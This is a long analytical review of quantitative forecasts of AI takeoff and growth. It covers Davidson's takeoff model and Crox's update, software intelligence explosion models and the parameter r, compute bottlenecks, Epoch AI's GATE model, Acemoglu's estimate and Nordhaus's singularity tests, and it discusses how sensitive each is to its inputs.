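Automating 20 percent of research tasks therefore multiplies research output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes late.

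Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out AI's help and gives eight years for growth of four powers of ten, at half a power a year. A more careful simulation of investment and its bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years, and adding automation cuts it to about five. He also thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating by itself after full automation, which is the question addressed by models that cover only software progress.

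### Which inputs carry the result

Davidson and the research group Epoch AI, which programmed the model, ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from his ranges. They discarded draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Biological Anchors gave with the same anchors. A tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100. The median takeoff lasted about three years, but the middle 80 percent of takeoffs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

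They also moved each input from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The computation needed for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap between the computation needed for 20 percent automation and for 100 percent. The next three were the penalty for adding researchers who duplicate one another's work, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work.

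The model's two most influential inputs were thus also among the hardest to measure, since the requirement came from brains and evolution and the gap from the loose comparisons above. The requirement also affects the date. When Davidson lowered its median to 10^31, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. With the requirement fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but full automation earlier, because useful AI arrives sooner and starts helping with research.

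Most of the human responses in the model speed AI up. Once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, the world "wakes up" and investment rises rapidly. The simulation has no delays in deploying AI or moving workers to new tasks, and no shortage of training data. In his personal estimates, Davidson made takeoff about 30 percent longer to account for ordinary delays, but he made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow AI out of caution. World3 had the opposite bias, since its critics wanted to add responses that would prevent a collapse.

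Both AI models also assume that some amount of computation would be enough to produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, so continued growth in computation must eventually reach it. Cotra left 10 percent of her probability for the possibility that this assumption is wrong, and treated that share as no transformative AI this century. Davidson reduced it to 4 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper.

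### New data in the same equations

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, using Epoch AI's measurements of recent trends. Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version.

Crox also replaced the anchor for full automation. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 embodied about 10^27 operations of effective compute and could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 percent to 100 percent automation would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Working upward from 2.5 percent, Crox estimated that full automation would require about 2 × 10^32 operations, less than a thousandth of Davidson's figure.

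The table gives the model's date for each combination. The third column is a rough check, calculated without any feedback by dividing the remaining distance by the growth rate, starting from 10^27 at the end of 2024.

| Requirement | Yearly growth in effective compute | Simple division | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2.5 times | 2047 | 2040 |
| 10^36 | 12 times | 2033 | Late 2034 |
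| 2 × 10^32 | 2.5 times | 2038 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 12 times | 2029 | Late 2028 |

With the newer figures, a single division gives a result within about a year of the full simulation's. The loop matters more when growth is slow, because AI then has years to help before the end.

Crox doubted that spending on training runs could keep rising at the same pace beyond about 2030, so his central scenario slows the growth of computation from 2025. It still reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. His aggressive scenario reaches it in 2026 and his conservative one in 2035, and the mean is 2030. The aggressive forecast was wrong, because AI had not automated the whole economy by December 2026. AI Futures (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, reports that the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with recent data. GATE, a later model that sets its requirement by the same method,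 gives 2034.

The growth rate is much better supported than Crox's other change, the 2.5 percent. Epoch AI measured the growth rate, whereas the 2.5 percent is an estimate that Crox admits is hard to ground in data. He thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was possible.

### Where the growth rate went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's input-by-input comparison finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* similarly finds that Cotra's hardware forecast for 2025 was off, but closer than that of a group of tournament forecasters. By Astral Codex Ten's count, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. (Crox's figures differ slightly because he used different estimates.) They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year,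 and it grew by a factor of about 3. This gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs, which neither modeler included, explain much of the rest.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She slowed this to a halving every two and a half years, reasoning that researchers cannot optimize directly for a transformative task as they can for a benchmark. Even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

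Over five years, the difference between growing 3.6 times and 10.7 times a year compounds to a factor of more than 200. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report, instead offered five arguments for later dates.

The equations survived because more computation and more efficient algorithms kept producing more capable AI at a pace researchers could measure, which was Cotra's central bet. Her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but the new approach to AI that he expected to upset the calculation had not appeared as of 2026. Correcting the inputs was therefore enough to bring the model close to current forecasts.

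This is better evidence than the recalibration of World3 to recent data, which left that model's turning point untested. Growth in computation has driven the Full Takeoff Model from the start, and its effects on AI ability have been visible since 2020. But the test covers only part of the model. The loop from automation to faster research had barely begun to matter when Crox made his update, and nobody can check the requirement for full automation until AI achieves it. A modeler can also get almost any date by adjusting that requirement, so agreement with current forecasts only weakly supports the number Crox chose.

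### How openly the modelers stated their doubts

Cotra and Davidson were both open about the weakness of their inputs. Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said she had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She marked the report as a work in progress and asked people not to share its key graphics on social media. Davidson called his own probabilities "massively in flux" and listed what the model omitted. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* let anyone change the inputs, which was part of the reason Crox could test new data. The World3 team did not publish its equations until two years after its book.

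Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful because it put limits on plausible dates. His defense holds for the claim that transformative AI was likely this century, but it works less well for the early end of the range. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, and Davidson's model, with corrected inputs, puts an even more demanding milestone at about that date.

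Cotra warned that her assumption about algorithmic progress was weak, but her warnings did not show how much it mattered. The caveat was one sentence in a 169-page document, while the wide range of anchors shaped the published probabilities. A formal sensitivity analysis that varied the growth rates along with the anchors could have shown that a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would move the median by decades.

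Astral Codex Ten thought the report would probably affect millions of dollars in funding, since Open Philanthropy was probably the largest funder of AI safety work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast he knew, with caveats. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gave general readers a single number for Davidson's result, about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs and AI that can do them all. Davidson's own estimate included a 10 percent chance of less than four months and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years.

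## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending, chips and software all advance together. A narrower group of models holds hardware and human staff fixed and lets only software improve. Software here means the algorithms, data and code that determine how much a developer gets out of its computers. An AI company can use better software almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for software progress that keeps accelerating while hardware and staff stay fixed.

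Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI's contribution to research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Both papers, written for the research organization Forethought, start from the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on a single number, *r*.

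### The threshold at *r* = 1

The number *r* is how many times software quality doubles with each doubling of cumulative research input, the total research done so far. If *r* is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as good.

Suppose developers have done 100 units of research and *r* is 1.2. To double their software they must multiply the total by 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, which takes 78 more units. The next doubling takes the total from 178 to 317, or 139 more units. That is 1.78 times as much work. But software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes only 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

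2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before, provided that twice as many researchers get twice as much done.

In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
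|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 21 months | 9.2 years | 61 years |
| 1 | Same length | 4.5 months | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.6 months | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

At 1.2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within three and a half years, so some limit has to stop the process. Davidson and Houlden therefore also had to estimate how good software could get, and they interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two accepted that the real uncertainty about this limit was much wider than the range in their Monte Carlo simulation.

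The two futures are hard to tell apart at first. The first two doublings take 8.5 months if *r* is 1.2 and 9.9 months if it is 0.8.

### How researchers estimate *r*

If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, *r* is software's growth rate divided by research effort's. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group, estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year and that the efficiency of running AI grew about 2.5-fold. Staff therefore doubled 1.24 times a year and efficiency 1.33 times, so *r* is 1.33 ÷ 1.24, or 1.07.

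Earlier researchers mostly used AI training efficiency and took their data from particular fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of papers published in a field as a proxy for research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
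| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, and the data behind them are weak. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now rely on. They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computation from 2022 to 2025. Each year, software efficiency tripled, computation grew 3.7-fold and staff grew 2.3-fold. With a weight of two thirds on computation, these figures give an *r* of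 about 0.96, half their estimate from language papers.

Measures of software progress differ even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the published estimates. The table combines them with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

| Yearly gain in software | What the estimate covers | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last |
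|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.47 | More than twice as long |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of the largest models | 1.07 | 4% shorter |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.28 | 14% shorter |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.46 | 20% shorter |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.68 | 35% shorter |

The choice of estimate for this one input therefore decides whether the model produces an explosion.

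### When experiments run short of computation

These estimates of *r* are of little help in predicting what happens when the number of researchers grows while the supply of computers stays fixed. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so millions of them could be waiting for the same machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion would require for different elasticities of substitution between research labor and computation.

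| Elasticity | Effect of ever more AI researchers on fixed hardware | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | Research effort grows as fast as labor | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly one | Research effort grows more slowly than labor | *r* above 3, if computation takes two thirds of research spending |
| Below one | Research effort reaches a ceiling | Ideas that become easier to find as software improves |

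Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI. The requirement in the middle row is also hard to meet. When Ho and Whitfill allowed for computation in this way, they had to divide their estimates by three, which brought all the central values below 1.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If companies responded by buying far more computation per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. This test gave an elasticity of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible.

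They then measured computation by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, because useful experiments may have to grow as those runs do. With that change the estimate was −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

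The same records can support both answers. At a hypothetical company, for example, wages stay constant while computation gets cheaper and the largest training runs grow eightfold.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of computation | $1 | $0.50 |
| Research computation per employee | 8 units | 32 units |
| Size of a near-frontier experiment | 1 unit | 8 units |
| Price of a near-frontier experiment | $1 | $4 |
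| Near-frontier experiments per employee | 8 | 4 |

The price of a unit of computation halved and the company bought four times as much, so the elasticity is 2. If we count experiments instead, the price quadrupled and the company bought half as many, so the elasticity is one half.

Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this puts training computation on both sides of the equation, so the estimated elasticity depends only on how headcount moved with prices after accounting for training computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development computation going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A different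 constant ratio would not have changed the estimates, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio shifted over time. Whitfill and Wu also co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI had made the bottleneck argument earlier, using evidence from manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at about 0.7. Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), first calculating how much unlimited AI labor could speed up software progress on fixed hardware if labor and computation had equal weight.

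| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Economists' estimates for other industries imply a maximum speedup of 2 to 100 times. Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible for AI research, since a company with unlimited expert labor could design better experiments, end failing ones early and optimize all its code. This is a direct judgment of the disputed quantity, though he based it partly on conversations with AI researchers.

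He also doubts that the manufacturing figures apply. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The measured elasticity tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize to use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganize this way in days or weeks.

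His best evidence on near-frontier experiments is that software progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen. The number fell because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computation. But software progress may itself have depended on bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain could come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training computation is plentiful and relatively small ones when it is scarce. If most improvements are like this, historical estimates of *r* are too high for a world with fixed hardware. But Epoch AI also notes that some earlier analyses used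 overly conservative estimates of software progress, and correcting them makes an explosion more likely.

Davidson concluded that the elasticity in AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case the bottleneck would matter little until AI labor had grown about 100,000-fold. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute for training would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

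### Two calculations from 2026

Tadepalli replaced a different assumption of standard models, that enough mediocre researchers are equal to one outstanding researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computation. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold research back, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks.

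He measured capability using METR's time horizons and the lengths of tasks in METR's test set. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The return on capability, the counterpart of *r*, is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 given above.

He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced an explosion, while 85 percent did in the fifth with the fastest. He left the computation needed for experiments out of the model, and a bottleneck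 there would lower the 49 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and calculated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

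The 15 percent threshold depends on their assumption that the return to research is 1. If the return is instead 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the loop would be just above it based on the same survey. This reverses the conclusion, though the substitution is rough because the two figures are based on different measures of research input.

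### What the equations settle in advance

Nordhaus's threshold for rising living standards creates the same kind of sensitivity, since a small change in one number reverses the outcome. But historical technical progress was well above his threshold, whereas central estimates of *r* range from 0.83 to 1.89, on both sides of 1. An elasticity below one also puts a ceiling on output, as an essential input does in Nordhaus's model. Varying *r* will not reveal that ceiling if the equations leave out computation.

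The form of the equation also affects whether growth becomes infinite. Most of these models make the speed of progress proportional to software raised to some power, so growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this follows from the choice of a power. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to *A* × log(*A*), where *A* is the level of AI, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

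Ord also discusses the generation time, the time an AI takes to produce its successor. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. In the example with *r* at 1.2, every doubling from the fifth onward takes less than three months, while Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

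The models hold hardware fixed, so they leave out the extra computers that companies would buy if AI research became this productive. That omission makes their estimates of progress conservative. The models also have no term for a company or government deciding to slow down.

### What policymakers are told

Chan and colleagues present this work to policymakers. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In the main text, they give *r* as 1.2 to 1.9 and write that if it stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial, but the uncertainty ranges, two of which extend below 1, are in an endnote.

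The year-and-a-half figure also depends on a number that the main text does not mention. The calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Most models assume that the pace at most doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it only doubled, with *r* unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

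Chan and colleagues ask governments to require AI companies to report the data needed for better estimates, including how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labor. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computation to see how much progress each team made. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the evidence they hoped companies would supply. Because it would be expensive, they suggested using AI in place of the human researchers, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

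## GATE: a model of AI and the world economy

The models of software progress leave out the rest of the economy, which pays for AI companies' computers and uses their products. In March 2025 Epoch AI released a model that includes it, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, economists' term for a model that links an economy to a physical or technical process. Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate is one of the best known. With its standard settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027.

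### From money to digital workers

In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI divides the model into three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. Each year the simulated world spends part of its output on computers, on chip research and on software research. Better software improves every computer already in use, while better chips improve only the new ones. Building quickly is expensive, because chip factories take years to build. If the world adds computers at a rate *u*, as a fraction of the existing stock per year, they cost

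[(1 + 2*u*)^4 − 1] / 8*u*

times the normal price. Adding 10 percent in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and adding 100 percent costs ten times.

The automation module ranks the world's labor tasks by difficulty and uses effective compute to calculate the share that AI can do. That share is 10 percent at the start of 2025. It begins to rise at about 10^30.5 operations, and each further tenfold increase automates another 15 percent of all tasks, until 10^36.5 operations automate everything. Epoch AI took the 10^36.5 figure from Cotra's Biological Anchors report. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation to run the finished system, but this can substitute for at most about a 300-fold increase in training compute.

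The economic module counts running AI systems as "digital workers", which replace people perfectly in any task that AI can do. A digital worker uses 10^15 operations a year in the easiest tasks and 10^24 in the hardest. The computation available at the start of 2025, 10^28 operations a year, could supply 10 trillion digital workers for the easiest tasks or, if AI could do them, 10,000 for the hardest. Output depends on labor tasks, with an exponent of 0.65, and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, with an exponent of 0.35.

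In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, computers, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, and tries to make people's consumption over the coming decades as valuable as possible. More computers automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest in computers.

### The default results

GATE has 42 inputs, including those for its optional parts, about a tenth as many as World3. The speed of automation depends mainly on two of them, the amount of computation needed for full automation and the gap between that amount and the amount at which automation begins. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations plausible for full automation.

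Some default values differ between the paper's tables and its text. The ceiling on software efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level in a table but 100,000 times in the text, and yearly spending on software research is $5 billion in one place and $10 billion in another.

When Epoch AI announced *GATE* (2025), its main result was that growth rises to between 6 and 60 percent a year while AI is automating the economy, 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025, and most of it comes before AI earns much. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which Epoch AI called unrealistic.

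The 23 percent figure for 2027 comes from the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, in which the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin ran through the default scenario. Both put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise by that much on average across all sectors, including mines where people dig ore by hand.

No full-year figure for 2026 exists yet, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated on December 4 that the world economy would grow by 3.2 percent this year. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), it expects 3.3 percent in 2027, about a seventh of GATE's figure. The OECD said that the boom in AI investment had lifted growth. GATE correctly has investment arriving before the gains from automation, but its default projections are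 far larger and faster than anything the OECD expects.

In the model's documentation, Epoch AI calls the results "conditional forecasts" and says they are not its own forecasts. It recommends using GATE to study broad patterns and says the numbers are much less reliable. GATE uses a computer search to look for the planner's best plan. The search can fail, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result survives. When it released the model, Epoch AI was still working out how robust the findings were.

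### What the equations settle in advance

The $20 trillion follows largely from the planner's foresight. In the basic version, the planner knows from the start exactly how much computation it will take to automate every task. Investing in a rush is expensive, so the best plan is to start at once. Real investors do not know whether AI will automate everything, and they would collect only part of the benefit if it did.

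Epoch AI added optional settings for both problems. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, by a default factor of eight. The other lets the planner suspect that automation will stall at some share of tasks. But the actual path in the model always leads to full automation, so the planner's doubts are always wrong. A user therefore cannot use this setting to see what happens if investors spend trillions and automation stops at 60 percent.

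The same assumption removes the main obstacle to growth. Labor tasks in GATE have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so any tasks that AI could never perform would eventually cap output per person. GATE has no such cap as long as computation can keep growing to the required level. Users can add a fixed stock of land or natural resources, but its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs is one, so it can slow growth without becoming essential in Nordhaus's sense.

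Technology outside AI never improves in GATE. The Sussex group criticized World3 for leaving out continuing technical progress, and the omission also makes growth in GATE too slow. Epoch AI explained that if AI also sped up research in other fields, many settings would produce growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. Holding other technology fixed therefore keeps the model solvable but prevents it from producing that kind of growth.

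AI does not speed up AI research directly either, because GATE measures research in dollars and smarter AI does not increase how much research a dollar buys. By default, doubling spending on software research speeds up software progress by only 10 percent, while each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by 20 percent. Spending therefore has to rise almost fivefold with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. In the terms of the software explosion models, *r* is about 0.44. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 1.25 for research labor and reduced it because extra money buys proportionally less extra labor.

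Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI along with the economist Ben Golub, objected to this part. In *Comments from Ryan*, he said GATE accounts better than earlier models for how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But he thought its treatment of software research, and of AI's ability to build factories faster, rested on "fatal assumptions" equivalent to ignoring superhuman AI. When he ran the most aggressive ready-made scenario, which uses 95th-percentile values, the result was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He also noted that GATE does not count the computation companies use for experiments, which he believed exceeded what they used for training.

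Benzell and Fradkin found the default growth absurdly fast, and Greenblatt found the takeoff too slow. Both criticisms can be right, because the planner's foresight speeds up growth in the first years and the missing research loop slows it in later years.

The economists also objected that GATE uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus replace each other as easily as any other two tasks. They acknowledged that macroeconomists often make this simplification. Epoch AI concedes that the relationship between human and AI labor is likely to change over time, and a fixed elasticity cannot represent an AI that starts as a specialist's assistant and later does the specialist's job.

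### Why Acemoglu's answer is so much smaller

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) arrives at less than 2 percent of extra US output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI will take over by the average saving in each. Early studies of language models suggested that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, and a study of computer vision suggested that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years. If AI cuts the cost of each by about 15 percent, productivity rises by

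0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percent in ten years. Extra investment roughly doubles the effect on output at most.

GATE's own equations show how much of the difference comes from the share of tasks. Suppose AI labor is so plentiful that the tasks it can do are no constraint, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and ordinary capital stays the same. When AI can do a share *x* of the tasks, output is at most

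(1 / (1 − *x*))^1.65

times what it would be without AI. This is Davidson's formula with GATE's default elasticity, adjusted for the 0.65 exponent on labor tasks. The table starts from the 10 percent that GATE treats as already automated.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest possible output (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 15% | 1.10 |
| 21% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 38 |
| 100% | No ceiling from labor |

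AI would have to roughly double its share of tasks within a year, from 10 to 21 percent, to produce 23 percent growth in that year. Acemoglu estimates that AI will take over about 5 percent of tasks in ten years. Using his figure in GATE's equation removes almost all of the growth. Output rises by at most 10 percent in a decade, or about 1 percent a year, whereas ten years of 23 percent growth would multiply it by about eight.

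The remaining difference, between 10 percent and less than 2 percent, comes mainly from how much AI cuts costs. In GATE, digital workers become almost free, while in Acemoglu's calculation AI makes a task only 15 percent cheaper.

Acemoglu's share describes the AI systems of a few years ago, and AI has improved far more since then than his inputs allowed. GATE's share comes from Cotra's estimates based on brains and evolution, so neither share measures what AI will do. The OECD's latest estimate, which lies between the two results, is that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 2 to 6 percent over ten years, if people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10 percent of individuals now use AI at work every day, and most companies that have adopted it have not reorganized their work around it.

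### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus had already proposed a way to check claims like GATE's. In a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), he recalled *The Limits to Growth* as an early computer model of stagnation, then considered the opposite idea, that computers and AI would make growth accelerate without limit. He wanted a "running scoreboard" of which way the economy was heading. He published the final version in a journal (Nordhaus 2021) and posted his data and code for others to use.

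His theory depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). Suppose labor and information capital have equal weight, the amount of labor is fixed and output starts at 1.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the information capital | Output with 10,000 times | Capital's share of income at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 9% |
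| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 16.7 | 652 | 86% |

At an elasticity of 0.8, output approaches a ceiling of 16. When the elasticity is above one, information capital comes to dominate production. Because the economy can then use its output to make more information capital, growth keeps accelerating. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank toward zero, but wages rose faster and faster.

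This gave him signs to look for in US data. He defined the singularity as the point when growth passes 20 percent a year, which happens in 2027 in GATE's default scenario. The table compares the draft's results with the mid-2026 version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly tracker, the closest thing to a rerun.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in the 2017 draft | Stanford's tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
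| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Omitted, hard to measure promptly |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, but a century or so away | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | Omitted, could go either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Two measures mild, one strong |
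| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Omitted for now |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) added other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation. As of May 2026, seven of its 12 indicators showed no evidence of a takeoff, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab found no decisive evidence overall.

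The lab labels an indicator "strong" by comparing it with what would be normal if it had stayed near its 2010 level, so an older trend that continued can earn the label. Capital's share of US income is one of the two strong indicators, but Nordhaus found it rising by nearly half a percentage point a year from 2000, long before chatbots. Output growth, which would be the most direct sign of a GATE-style boom, remained near its historical average.

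Nordhaus's dates are less reliable than his tests. He noted that growth in his simulation passed 20 percent when capital's share reached 80 percent, then extended the recent trend in a straight line to get a date of about 2100, give or take 20 years. But growth in information capital accelerates in his model once the process is under way, so a straight line fitted to its early years will tend to put the date too late.

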